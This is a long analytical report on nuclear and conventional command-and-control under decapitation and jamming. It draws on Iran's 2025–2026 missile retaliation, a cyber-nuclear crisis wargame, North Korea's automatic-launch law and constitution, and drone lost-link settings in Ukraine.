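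The loss of commanders explains the delay better than the shortfall. Khamenei survived, and he named successors to Bagheri, Rashid and Salami the same day and a new head of the Aerospace Force by the next. If Iran had mainly lacked people to give orders, it should have fired the missing missiles once these men took over. But Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) puts Iran's total for the whole war, which ended on 24 June, at between 370 and 550 ballistic missiles. The same article argues that the deaths of officers at several levels also made the later salvos less coordinated. That is plausible, but a force with working launchers and new commanders would probably have come much closer to 1,000.

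According to Deccan Herald's *Sheltering in a bunker, Iran's supreme leader names potential successors*, Khamenei also suspended electronic communications so that Israel could not find him, and mostly spoke to his commanders through a trusted aide. An enemy that can kill anyone who transmits can therefore make leaders cut their own links, without jamming or hacking them.

### February 2026: a quick reply in small salvos

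The second attack began just before 10 a.m. on 28 February, according to New Lines Magazine's *Iran's Supreme Leader Is Dead, but Its People Remain in Peril* (2026). American officials said the attackers had taken advantage of a meeting between Khamenei and senior officials. The strikes killed Khamenei, the defense minister, the head of the supreme leader's military office, and Mohammad Pakpour, who had replaced Salami as head of the Guards. Bagheri's successor as chief of the general staff also died. CBS put the number of leaders killed at 40 or more.

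Iran fired 20 barrages of ballistic missiles at Israel that day, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, February 28, 2026* (2026). It also fired at American bases in Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Qatar and Jordan. The totals are uncertain. An Israeli military correspondent counted 170 ballistic missiles fired at Israel and the American bases together, while the Middle East Forum gives 137 missiles and 209 drones for the Emirates alone, which would leave very few missiles for Israel and the bases in other countries. By the end of the next day, the Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain had reported intercepting a total of 307 ballistic missiles and 969 drones.

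Iran was not paralyzed, but its fire at Israel was weak, the kind of retaliation Bracken calls "ragged". The barrages reportedly contained only two to four missiles each, and their number fell from 20 to four over the following day. The Institute for the Study of War judged the first day's attacks on Israel to be much lighter than those of June 2025. Iran's missiles and drones did not arrive together in the large numbers that most easily overwhelm defenses. The institute's analysts suspected a shortage of usable launchers and poor coordination between units. The institute's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 1, 2026* (2026) cited unnamed sources who told an anti-government outlet that orders were not getting through and that some commanders had stopped reporting to their bases for fear of being bombed.

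### Thirty-one provincial commands

Many commentators attribute Iran's endurance to what its military calls mosaic defense. Mohammad Ali Jafari, a Guards general, introduced the idea in 2005, after watching the United States bring down Saddam Hussein's centralized government in Iraq within weeks. In 2008, as commander of the Guards, he divided the force into 31 provincial commands that could each keep fighting without orders from Tehran. According to the Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026), each command has its own intelligence, weapons and chain of command, and can call up the Basij, a volunteer militia.

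Jafari designed this structure mainly to resist an invasion. Farzin Nadimi, a specialist on the Iranian military quoted in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, said it was meant to help provincial units defend against "an outside invading force". A provincial commander who has lost contact with Tehran can ambush a tank column without knowing much about the wider war. Choosing targets in another country is harder because the commander needs to know whether that country has joined the war and whether diplomats are trying to keep it out.

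It is also unclear how many of the long-range weapons the provincial commands controlled. CAPSS (2026), an Indian research center, says each had its own stocks of missiles and drones. But the NESA Center's *Constrained Shield* (2026) notes that open sources consistently place the ballistic missiles under the Aerospace Force, a separate branch of the Guards. If those sources are right, the 31 commands may have had little role in firing the missiles that hit Israel and the Gulf.

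Other preparations probably mattered more to the missile force. Reuters reporters Hafezi and McDowall wrote in *La Guardia Revolucionaria de Irán toma el mando* that the Guards had expected to lose their leaders and had delegated responsibilities to lower ranks before the attack. The deputy defense minister said every commander had named successors two to three ranks down. Gulf News' *Khamenei takes steps to secure succession amid assassination fears* relays a New York Times account that Khamenei had arranged four layers of replacements for important posts and authorized a small group of officials to make decisions alone if communications failed in wartime.

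Naming a successor helps when a commander dies but the links still work, because the unit soon has someone new to obey. If the links are cut, the successor cannot reach the unit, which then needs instructions it received earlier. Iran had prepared for both cases by 2026, so it is difficult to tell how much of its quick reply came from officers obeying new superiors and how much from officers following earlier instructions.

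### The drones that hit Oman

On 1 March, two Iranian drones struck the port of Duqm in Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. The Jerusalem Post reported that one hit housing for foreign workers and injured one worker, and that debris from the other fell near fuel tanks without causing damage. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera the same day that the attack was "not our choice". In the same interview, he described Iran's units as isolated and acting on general instructions given in advance. According to the Arab Times, he added that the government had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets.

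If Araghchi was telling the truth, the attack on Duqm shows how an advance instruction can go wrong. An officer told to attack ports that the American military uses could reasonably have chosen Duqm, because the US Navy had had regular access since 2019 and the port can handle ships that carry military vehicles. But the officer would not have known, or would not have been able to weigh, that Iran still needed Oman as a mediator. Whoever wrote the instruction could have listed Oman as off limits, but could not have foreseen every country that would become useful once the war started.

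The port has military value, so it is also possible that somebody in Tehran ordered the strike and Araghchi disowned it to save the relationship. Other incidents are just as ambiguous. Turkey said it intercepted an Iranian missile near its border on 4 March, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of firing drones at an airport the next day. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both. RFE/RL suggests that stray or unauthorized fire could explain these incidents, but navigation errors could also explain them.

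According to Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026), Michael Connell, an American expert on the Iranian military, had warned years earlier that Jafari's reforms might cause unintended escalation, particularly in the Persian Gulf. Escalation in the Gulf did follow, though nobody has shown that it was unintended. The United Arab Emirates closed its embassy in Tehran, Saudi Arabia reserved the right to respond, and Britain reportedly let American aircraft use two of its bases to attack Iranian missile sites.

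### The order to stop

On 7 March, President Masoud Pezeshkian, a member of the three-man council standing in for the supreme leader, apologized to neighboring countries in a video that looked hastily made. He said that the armed forces had lost their commanders and acted on their own initiative. *Iranian President Apologizes to Neighbors and Rejects U.S. Surrender Demand* (Tag, 2026) reports that he described their authority as a kind of "fire at will". The council had now ordered them not to attack neighboring countries unless an attack on Iran came from there.

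The attacks continued. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Morning Special Report, March 7, 2026* (2026) recorded two drone strikes on the Emirates between the night of 6 March and the following afternoon, one of them on Dubai's airport. Saudi Arabia intercepted eight drones and a ballistic missile over roughly the same period. The council had met only on 6 March, so some units may have fired before the order reached them.

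The order left room for more attacks, because an officer who believed that American aircraft were flying from a base in a Gulf state could treat that state as an exception. Soon after the president's speech, the armed forces' spokesman, General Abolfazl Shekarchi, said that Iran had "not hit countries that did not provide space for America to invade our country". In effect, he was defending the strikes for which Pezeshkian had just apologized. The Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) pointed out that the American strikes had not come from the Gulf states under attack.

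Stopping a scattered force is harder than starting it, even when everyone wants to obey. Suppose each of 31 commands has an independent 90 percent chance of receiving an order on a given day. An order to retaliate would reach about 28 of them, enough to carry out the retaliation. But an order to stop has to reach all 31, and the chance of that is about 4 percent. If headquarters repeats the order the next day, the chance that every command has heard it rises to about 73 percent. In a real war that chance would rise more slowly, because bombing tends to cut off the same units day after day.

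Commanders can also give an instruction to attack before the war, while the links still work, but they usually have to send the order to stop during the war, over whatever links have survived. Officers who receive that order have reason to be suspicious, because an enemy would want to send them a false one. If they cannot authenticate it, obeying is safest for the ceasefire, but ignoring it may be safer for the country's defense.

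Instructions that expire would reduce the problem. Eisenhower's commanders were supposed to lose their authority as soon as they could reach the president or a successor. A government could also limit its instructions to a set number of days or missiles, after which the unit would hold fire until it received new orders. The enemy would then have a reason to keep the link cut until the authority ran out, but a force that had retaliated for several days would have done most of what deterrence requires. It is not publicly known whether Iran's general instructions had any such limit.

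### How much central control survived

The Middle East Forum commentary found the first salvos too well coordinated for isolated units and notes that Iran attacked the Emirates, Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours. The Guards had lost more commanders by 7 March than on the first day, so it would be odd if control had been missing at the start and then returned. The commentary suggests that Iran was running out of missiles and wanted its restraint to look like a choice.

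The argument gives strong reason to doubt that units chose their first targets alone, but less reason to doubt that they were following advance instructions. A salvo planned in January would look just as coordinated on 28 February whether or not anyone in Tehran was alive to order it. Distinguishing advance instructions from live orders would require knowing whether the units adapted to events that the plan could not have covered.

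Some evidence suggests they did have direction. On the first day, the Guards announced that the strikes were part of an operation named True Promise 4, so somebody could still speak for the force. According to 19FortyFive, sources told Reuters that the Guards, more than senior government leaders, were coordinating the waves of missiles and drones across the Gulf. In April, an anti-government outlet reported that Pezeshkian had blamed two of the most senior commanders for "unilaterally" escalating the attacks on Gulf states. One was Ahmad Vahidi, who had taken over the Guards after Pakpour's death. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* (2026), the other was Ali Abdollahi, the chief of the general staff.

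If that report is right, many of the strikes came from commanders who had contact with their forces and did not want to stop. The president could not overrule them because, as the Associated Press explains, the Guards had answered only to Khamenei. Israel and the United States had killed the one person the missile force was bound to obey, which made it harder for Iran to stop firing as well as to start. Reuters' *Iran's Guards Seize Wartime Power, Blunting Supreme Leader's Role* (2026) found two months later that the country still had no single undisputed arbiter, although Khamenei's son Mojtaba had become supreme leader in March.

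Araghchi and Pezeshkian had a motive to blame isolated units, since both were trying to calm Iran's neighbors. In a later interview with The New Arab (*Iran's Araghchi denies attacks on Gulf civilian sites, offers investigation*), Araghchi, the foreign minister, denied that Iran had attacked civilian sites in the Gulf and defended its strikes on American bases there. These statements are hard to reconcile with an apology for attacks by leaderless troops. The most likely account is that the Guards' surviving leaders directed most of the campaign, and that some units with poor communications fired on older instructions.

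### What else changed between the wars

Advance instructions were only one of several differences between June 2025 and February 2026:

| | June 2025 | February and March 2026 | Likely effect on Iran's reply in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Israel achieved surprise | A large American buildup preceded the attack | Faster |
| **Launchers** | Israel disabled many in the first hours, partly from inside Iran | The attackers struck launchers again, but Iran had rebuilt its stock of missiles | Uncertain |
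| **Targets** | Almost entirely Israel | Israel and nearby Gulf states | Larger, because drones reach the Gulf quickly |
| **Attackers' aims** | To damage nuclear and military sites and kill commanders | To topple the government as well | Larger, because Iran had less reason to hold back |
| **Supreme leader** | Alive and appointing successors | Dead on the first day | Slower and less coordinated |

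Iran may have responded faster in 2026 in large part because it had warning. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that the buildup gave Iran time to coordinate its responses and plan for several contingencies. A crew that expects an attack can have its missiles loaded and its targets chosen, so it will fire sooner than a surprised crew, whatever its rules about lost contact. Iran also had a wider choice of targets in 2026, which inflates that year's totals. It seems to have done worse than in 2025 on the most directly comparable measure, the missiles fired at Israel.

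By contrast, Iran replied faster after losing Khamenei, its supreme leader, than it had when he was alive to appoint new generals. Better warning is unlikely to explain all of the difference. The successors and advance instructions probably helped to shorten the delay, but they could not replace destroyed launchers or coordinate the remaining ones in large salvos. They therefore did much more to prevent paralysis than to prevent a weak response.

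A short delay also did Iran less harm than it might do a nuclear power. In June 2025 Iran was delayed by a day and then fired for eleven more. A state with a small nuclear force might not be able to wait a day, so advance instructions would be more useful to it. But a mistake like the one Araghchi described at Duqm could then destroy a city instead of injuring a worker.

Iran's leaders do not seem to think decentralization was enough. After the 2025 war they created a Defense Council, a small body meant to speed up wartime decisions. In August 2026, when Iran and the United States were fighting again after a spring ceasefire, Mojtaba Khamenei told Abdollahi to finish merging the general staff with the wartime headquarters, which his father had separated in 2016. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the merger is meant to help the Guards and the regular army coordinate and to make decisions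 faster, both of which the two decapitation campaigns had made harder. The merger should also make a stop order easier to issue, but it gives an attacker one headquarters to destroy instead of two.

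## Whether fear of paralysis pushes states toward automatic launch

Governments choose what their weapons do when the command link is cut, and they can change that choice. A government that expects an enemy to cut the link might let subordinates fire without orders, or let a machine do it. Threatening the command link of a force that holds fire by default could therefore push it closer to launching by default, which anyone able to fake a loss of command could exploit. Researchers have tested part of this idea in a wargame, and North Korea has written its response to the threat into law.

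### A crisis game with four kinds of team

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams between 2018 and 2020 (*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023). Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of Our State, a nuclear power disputing a territory called Gray Region with an equally strong neighbor, Other State. In the first crisis, Other State stirs up a revolt in Gray Region, declares the territory its own and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades Our State, mobilizes its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

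Every team learned from two handouts whether Other State had access to Our State's nuclear command network and whether Our State had access to Other State's. Both handouts described a cyberattack in nearly the same words. It would probably succeed, and it would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time, which is the paralysis that advocates of an American dead hand fear. Random assignment gave some teams both a vulnerable network and access to their opponent's, some only one of these, and some neither.

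The researchers compared three predictions. One was that teams that feared for their own network might strike first or loosen their control over the weapons. Another was that uncertainty might instead make them cautious. The third was that the real danger might come from teams too confident about attacking the rival's network.

| What the team had | Teams in the first and second crises | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Cyberattack on rival's command network, second crisis | Nuclear attack, second crisis |
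|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weakness and way in** | 30 and 26 | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| **Way in only** | 27 and 24 | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| **Weakness only** | 30 and 23 | 28% | Just over 30%, combined with the group below | None |
| **Neither** | 28 and 24 | 28% | Just over 30%, combined with the group above | None |

No team launched a nuclear attack in the first crisis. In the second, almost 90 percent of the teams with a way into the rival's command network put their nuclear forces on alert, and the teams with only a weakness were the least likely to do so. Nearly a third of the teams without a way in planned to attack the rival's network even though they had no cyber weapon to use.

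The percentages for nuclear attacks correspond to about five teams with only a way in and three with both. If having a way in made no difference, the chance that all eight would come from the half of the teams that had one was less than 1 percent. The gap between five and three could easily be luck, and so could the difference of six or seven teams in alerts during the first crisis.

Having a way into the rival's network was also associated with plans for counterforce attacks, which aim to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons or its ability to launch them. In the second crisis, 43 teams described such attacks in their written plans. Twenty planned to use the cyberattack for this purpose, and another 19 planned to combine it with other strikes. The remaining four planned counterforce strikes without it, and none of them had a way in. Schneider and colleagues do not break these counts down by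 condition, but they report that teams with only a way in were more likely to choose air or naval strikes on the rival's nuclear forces. One such team planned to disable the command network, destroy the nuclear weapons with conventional attacks, retake the lost territory and make the other country surrender.

### What the teams with a weakness did

Fear of paralysis did not make teams fire first. No team's written plan linked using nuclear weapons to worry about its own network. Among teams that had only a weakness in their own network, 60 percent of players in the first crisis and 48 percent in the second said the weakness had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. For some, this restraint reflected doubt that the weapons would work, and one player said "we didn't think we'd be able to" use them. These results count against Blair's argument that leaders who expect to be paralyzed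 are tempted to strike preemptively, at least as an account of how they first react.

But some of these teams changed the default. A team with a weakness planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its forces, and another wanted to move its command network to "an autonomous level". A third would have announced that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. The most worrying plan came from a team with both a weakness and a way in. During the first crisis, before any invasion, it authorized lower-level commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and told Other State that it had done this.

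Under that last plan, a cyberattack that caused no explosion could start a nuclear war. The commanders would also have had to decide whether a lost link meant a successful attack or an equipment failure, without being able to ask headquarters. The team had written a rule close to default-to-launch to discourage the other side from cutting its link.

How often teams did this is unknown. The response form in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* listed 16 actions, including nuclear alert and nuclear attack, but not predelegation or automation, so those choices appeared only when a team thought to write them in. The researchers say that many teams did but give no rates, so the four conditions can't be compared as they can for alerts. All four plans quoted above came from teams with a weakness. This fits the claim that weakness encourages such rules, but the researchers chose which plans to quote.

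They conclude that overconfidence about attacking the rival's network is the greater danger and the pull toward predelegation and automation is the lesser one. The table supports the first conclusion fairly well. The second is plausible but rests on examples.

### How much the game can show

The researchers deliberately made the cyberattack unrealistically powerful. They note that it would be unlikely to work unless a state had built a highly centralized command network with few backups. If even a severe weakness did not lead teams to strike first, a milder one probably would not either. But players who had an almost certain way to disarm a rival may have been bolder than real leaders, who would have more reason to doubt that the attack would work.

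Each crisis lasted one move and had no live opponent, so no team saw what happened after it automated its forces. A team could also create a dead hand just by writing a sentence, whereas a government has to build the system, test it and persuade its generals to trust it. Soviet leaders went through that process and rejected the automatic version. The players included officials and officers but also students, and only 16 percent said they had nuclear expertise.

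The wargame's most important limit for this question is that its two states were equally strong. Fear of paralysis is probably worst in a country that faces a much stronger enemy. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, published three years after the wargame study, Schneider expects that a new nuclear state like North Korea would need only "a small nudge" about the weakness of its command network to use nuclear weapons first. The game didn't test this, because no team played a weak state.

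### Why weaker states take more risks

In *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (2019), the political scientist Daryl Press explains why such a state might loosen its control. He estimates that even the United States has only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with hundreds of missile, bomber and submarine targets. A poorer state has fewer sites and less money to make them mobile. Accurate conventional weapons can now destroy hardened bunkers, and better sensors make it harder to hide a command post by moving it. A short delay in orders may give an attacker enough time for a disarming strike, so even modest damage to the command system can look like the start of one.

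A state that fears paralysis may put its forces on higher alert, scatter its missiles and let more people launch them. Press points out that a state that scatters its missiles also needs to let more people launch them, because killing one leader would paralyze missiles that all waited for that leader's order. But letting more people launch makes an unauthorized launch more likely. A rival that sees missiles leaving their bases and emergency radios coming on may also strike first because it thinks a nuclear attack is about to begin.

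A state's response also depends on what it wants its nuclear weapons to do. For simple retaliation, the network only has to carry one order to attack targets chosen in advance. North Korea, Pakistan and Russia also rely on nuclear weapons to offset their enemies' stronger conventional forces, which might mean firing a few during a war to make the enemy stop. To do that, leaders need to know how the battle is going and which of their missiles have survived, send precise orders, and still be able to negotiate afterward. Bombing could make this plan impossible while leaving the state able to retaliate. Such states may therefore take risky precautions well before they fear total paralysis.

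Press describes alerts, dispersal and predelegation as precautions, all of which leave the launch decision to people. His argument explains why a weak state would give launch authority to lower-level commanders, but it does not show that the state would give that authority to a machine.

### North Korea's 2022 law

South Korea openly plans to attack North Korea's leaders. Its "Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation" concept targets the people and headquarters that make decisions, while its "Kill Chain" concept calls for precision strikes on missile launchers that are about to fire. Davenport (2022) reports in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* that the United States and South Korea have also rehearsed decapitation strikes in joint exercises.

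In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law on its nuclear forces that appears to respond to this threat. It gives the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, sole authority over nuclear weapons. Under the law, if the command system "is placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces", then "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. Davenport reads the clause as a warning that killing the leaders would not disarm the country.

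The timing fits the idea that threats to command produce riskier defaults, since a new government in Seoul was then emphasizing Kill Chain. But North Korea's arsenal was also growing, and any state with more weapons in more places needs rules for ordering their use. The law is good evidence that Kim feared decapitation, but weaker evidence that this fear alone produced the clause.

### What the 2026 constitution changed

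In May 2026 many news outlets reported that North Korea had changed its constitution to require an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy killed Kim Jong-un. Fox News's *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (Sinkewicz, 2026) repeated the claim from a report in The Telegraph. The Week's *'Terrified' Kim Jong-un ensures nuclear launch if he is killed by enemy* (2026) presented the change as a reaction to the war in Iran, where Israel and the United States had killed Ali Khamenei that February.

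The claim is based on a confusion between North Korea's constitution and its 2022 law. The sentence that The Week quoted as new comes almost word for word from the law, which the country adopted more than three years before Khamenei's death. The constitution's nuclear clause, Article 89, contains no order to launch. As translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the country's top state body. The chairman, Kim, "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state's nuclear command organization.

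Under Article 89, Kim "may" delegate, so he has a choice while he is alive, whereas a constitution that ordered an automatic strike would take the choice away from whoever survived. The institute's commentary uses "should" at one point, which would make the article sound like an instruction, but its full translation uses "may", and so does 38 North, a website on North Korea published by the Stimson Center in Washington. ConstitutionNet's *North Korea's amended constitution redefines borders and rejects reunification* likewise carried a summary from the news site NK News that described the provision as delegation.

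These early accounts relied on a text that the South Korean government released. In November 2026 North Korea itself posted the constitution online. Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, found that the posted text confirmed the changes reported earlier, and Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, reported a similar assessment by a South Korean newspaper.

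38 North's *Quick Take* says Article 89 very probably changed nothing in practice and only made existing war plans public. The Institute for the Study of War considers the article a new development because North Korea had never before mentioned delegating nuclear command. The institute is right that the wording is new, but 38 North's reading is safer on how the article affects the weapons, since a government can give its generals secret orders without amending its constitution. It is also uncertain whether parliament added the article in March 2026, after Khamenei's death. 38 North thinks the published text probably combines changes from several sessions since 2021.

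### What "automatically" could mean

Nothing published shows that North Korea has a machine that fires by itself, like the version of Perimeter that Soviet officials rejected, although the word "automatically" in its nuclear law suggests one. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* points out that the law also creates an organization, whose members Kim chooses, to help him both decide to use nuclear weapons and carry out that decision. That implies people would be involved.

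They consider five ways Kim could allow his weapons to be used without him. He could name a successor who would take over the decision. He could decide to launch but leave the details to the military. He could authorize officers to fire if they lost contact with him, or restrict that authority to units with short-range weapons. Or he could prepare a launch order in advance and hand it to his commanders when he feared an attack was about to kill him. They call this last option the "automatic" model and think the law comes closest to it.

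On this reading, the launch would be automatic because nobody would reconsider it. Officers would still launch the weapons, but they would be carrying out a prepared order against targets already chosen, and they could stop it only by disobeying. Until Kim hands over the order, the force defaults to hold. 38 North suggests that warheads and missiles might be kept in separate places under separate commands until a crisis. Once Kim had handed over the order, the force would come close to default-to-launch, because a single event would release the weapons without a further decision.

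The arrangement suits a ruler who trusts nobody. Naming a successor would create a rival, and Kim has replaced his senior officers far more often than his father or grandfather did, so he seems unlikely to give them much discretion. But an attacker could exploit this distrust, because if Kim dies before he hands over the order, his officers may have nothing to carry out.

Ankit Panda, a nuclear analyst quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, instead thought the law's wording might mean that a senior official would have authority to order a strike if Kim were killed. Article 89 makes that reading somewhat more likely, because it names a body that could receive the authority. 38 North now also says that the 2022 law provided for passing authority down, although its earlier study found nothing in the law to suggest that a successor would take command.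 Under this reading, the official could also refuse to order a strike, perhaps to save his own life.

The clause may also be mostly a threat, with no working procedure behind it. North Korea would gain some deterrence from the clause alone, since an enemy cannot safely test whether it is a bluff. A prepared order has to reach the missile units during a war, and the 2022 study expressed doubt that the system would hold up under that stress. If Kim shares that doubt, he may feel pressure to fire before he loses the chance.

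### What might count as danger to command

By published accounts, Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions. The North Korean clause requires only that the command system be "in danger" because of an attack, so it could apply before any nuclear explosion, while Kim is alive and contact has not been lost. Somebody has to judge when the system is in danger.

A conventional missile that hit Kim's bunker would plainly qualify. Beyond that, the threshold is uncertain:

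- Bombing of air defense radars or military telephone exchanges might count, particularly if they also served the nuclear forces. Press writes that almost every major American operation since 1991 has opened with attacks on radars, communications and leaders.
- A cyberattack might count if somebody discovered it and did not take it for a fault.
- An ordinary power cut or a broken cable should not count, because the clause requires a hostile attack. But an officer in a bunker during a war would have little reason to assume that a dead line was an accident.

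The law also permits nuclear use even earlier, if an attack on "important strategic objects" appears to be on the way. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* contrasts this provision with North Korea's 2013 law, which referred to deterring and answering attacks. It suggests the newer provision is meant to deter operations against the leadership.

A broad trigger covers a conventional decapitation strike, which Perimeter's published rules did not, but it gives up the best protection against error, the requirement that a nuclear explosion be detected. A third party that wanted a war in Korea would have to convincingly fake only an attack on the command system, rather than a nuclear explosion, when North Korean officers already expected an attack from Seoul or Washington.

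### What allied planners should infer

South Korean and American planners cannot count on a decapitation strike to prevent a nuclear launch, but they should not assume that it would cause one. Much depends on whether Kim has already ordered a launch or delegated the authority to launch. Suppose, for illustration, that in a serious crisis there is a 60 percent chance that he has, and a 50 percent chance that some unit with a working missile would then act on it after his death. Killing him would then have a 30 percent chance of leading to a nuclear launch. On a quiet day, the chance that he has done so might be only 5 percent, and with the same 50 percent chance that a unit would act, the chance of a launch would be 2.5 percent.

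The difference gives both sides a reason to act early. Anyone determined to kill Kim would do better to strike before the order goes out, so Kim has a reason to issue it at the first sign of trouble, when he knows least about what is happening. He also has a reason to hold back, because officers who have the order could misuse it. The allies might see warheads moving to missiles, or missiles leaving their bases, but they would probably not see the order itself.

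Planners also have to consider attacks that are not aimed at Kim. Press would be surprised if a major conventional war in Korea did not become nuclear. Conventional bombing can accidentally damage nuclear command even where conventional and nuclear forces share no equipment. Intelligence officers may mistake what a building is for, and damage to one network can spread to another. Senior officers may also have nuclear duties that the attacker doesn't know about. A commander trying to stop North Korean artillery from firing on Seoul might cut a nuclear command link by mistake.

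The Institute for the Study of War notes that North Korea is spreading its nuclear weapons among more kinds of launcher, and that mobile units hiding in remote areas could lose contact with headquarters. Delegation would help those units only if they received launch authority before the link failed. The institute fears that Kim might provoke the South more often if he believed his forces could survive an attack on their command, but it concedes that nobody knows whether he would delegate.

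The wargame suggests why allied leaders may find it hard to leave North Korea's command network alone. Most teams with a way into the rival's network used it once the crisis became serious, and many considered this less escalatory than bombing. Against North Korea, that could be a serious misjudgment, because a cyberattack meant to prevent a launch might itself be the danger to command that the 2022 law describes. Schneider and colleagues urge states to build networks with fewer central hubs, so that rivals are less confident they can disable them. Applied to Korea, this would mean that the allies might be safer if Kim trusted his command links more, but South Korea's strategy depends on weakening that trust.

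## Drones and other autonomous weapons under jamming

Drone crews in Ukraine lose contact with their aircraft every day because both armies jam radio signals along much of the front. Drones are therefore a test of whether threats to a command link push its owner toward automation. Their warheads are small, and their designers can see what went wrong and change a drone's default response to a lost link within weeks.

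### What a drone does on losing contact

Most drones depend on two kinds of radio signal. A control link carries the operator's commands and usually sends video back. Satellite navigation, such as GPS, lets the drone work out its position. If the control link fails, the autopilot follows a setting chosen before takeoff.

| Setting | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|
| **Circle and wait** | The attack stops, and the drone burns fuel where gunners can shoot at it |
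| **Land** | The attack stops, and the enemy may capture the drone |
| **Return home** | The attack stops, and the drone's course may reveal where its crew is |
| **Continue to a chosen target** | Little, except that the operator can no longer call off the strike |
| **Select a target itself** | Little protection, but the drone may hit something its owner would have spared |

The first three settings are forms of default-to-hold. A drone that continues to a chosen target is carrying out an order it has already received, much like a missile after launch. Only the last setting resembles default-to-launch, because the loss of contact lets the machine make a choice that a person would otherwise make.

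If weapons hold by default when their command link is cut, an adversary benefits more directly from jamming drones than from cutting the links to nuclear forces. One jammer may stop every drone of the same type within range, and its crew can see within seconds whether the jamming worked and try again if it did not. Most of this benefit disappears if the drones continue to their targets instead.

Returning home has a further weakness, because the drone has to navigate there. An enemy who can also interfere with satellite navigation might make the drone drift or lead it somewhere else.

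### The RQ-170 and false navigation signals

In early December 2011, Iran obtained a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan said that operators had lost control of an unarmed drone over western Afghanistan the week before. Iran showed the aircraft on television on 8 December, and President Barack Obama said four days later that the United States had asked for it back.

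Iran said its electronic warfare specialists had brought the drone down. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that month that Iran had first jammed the control link, which made the drone switch to autopilot. Iran then sent false navigation signals, the engineer said, so that the drone landed in Iran while its computer placed it at its base in Afghanistan. The engineer attributed the damage to the drone's underside to a difference of a few meters in altitude between the two places.

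American officials blamed a malfunction, and no public evidence settles how Iran got the drone. Military GPS receivers can use encrypted signals that are very hard to imitate, and an aircraft like this would normally also have instruments that track its movement without any outside signal. The engineer's account seems to require that the drone relied on unencrypted civilian signals, which jamming might have forced it to do. But a drone with a failed engine or faulty software could also have come down in one piece.

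Six months later, in June 2012, a demonstration showed that part of the Iranian story was possible for a simpler aircraft. A University of Texas team led by the engineer Todd Humphreys sent false GPS signals from about half a mile away to a small civilian helicopter drone hovering at White Sands, New Mexico. The signals made the drone appear to be rising, so its autopilot took it down until a safety pilot intervened. The team did not need to break the control link. The drone used civilian GPS signals, which carry no authentication, so the test is weak evidence about whether the same method would have worked on an RQ-170.

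### How drones in Ukraine got around jamming

Many of the drones that attack vehicles and soldiers in Ukraine are small "first-person-view" aircraft, which pilots steer using video from an onboard camera. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Jamming was one of several causes.

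The command link is hardest to maintain in the last part of the flight, when the drone is far from its pilot and close to any jammer that protects the target. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot and the jammer transmit with equal power, and the drone is 10 kilometers from the pilot but 500 meters from the jammer, the jamming arrives (10/0.5)² = 400 times as strong as the pilot's commands. Hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

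Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack even if the command link fails. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone then tracks the target and steers toward it. In a March 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate of such drones at around 70 to 80 percent, compared with 10 to 20 percent for manually flown ones. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need an average of about 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7.

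These estimates don't come from a controlled trial, and units that receive better drones may also have better pilots. Even an improvement half as large would give an army a strong reason to buy the software. A few teams in the wargame by Schneider and colleagues planned to use automation when they feared for their command network, and engineers in Ukraine have already built such automation for crews who now use it.

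The armies also found a way to protect the link. A fiber-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it that carries the pilot's commands, so radio jamming can't block them. Russia began using these drones widely in 2024, notably against Ukrainian supply roads in the Kursk region, and Ukraine then built its own. The spool adds weight, and the cable can snag on trees or break, which limits the drone's range and the warhead it can carry. But the pilot can watch the target and turn the drone away until the moment of impact. Jamming therefore doesn't always lead armies to automate their drones, at least where they can build a link that resists it.

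### Weapons that attack the jammer

A jammer has to transmit, so some weapons can home on its signal. The American HARM missile, which Ukraine has used since 2022, homes on radar transmissions. In May 2024 the US Air Force ordered seekers that would let glide bombs supplied to Ukraine home on GPS jammers.

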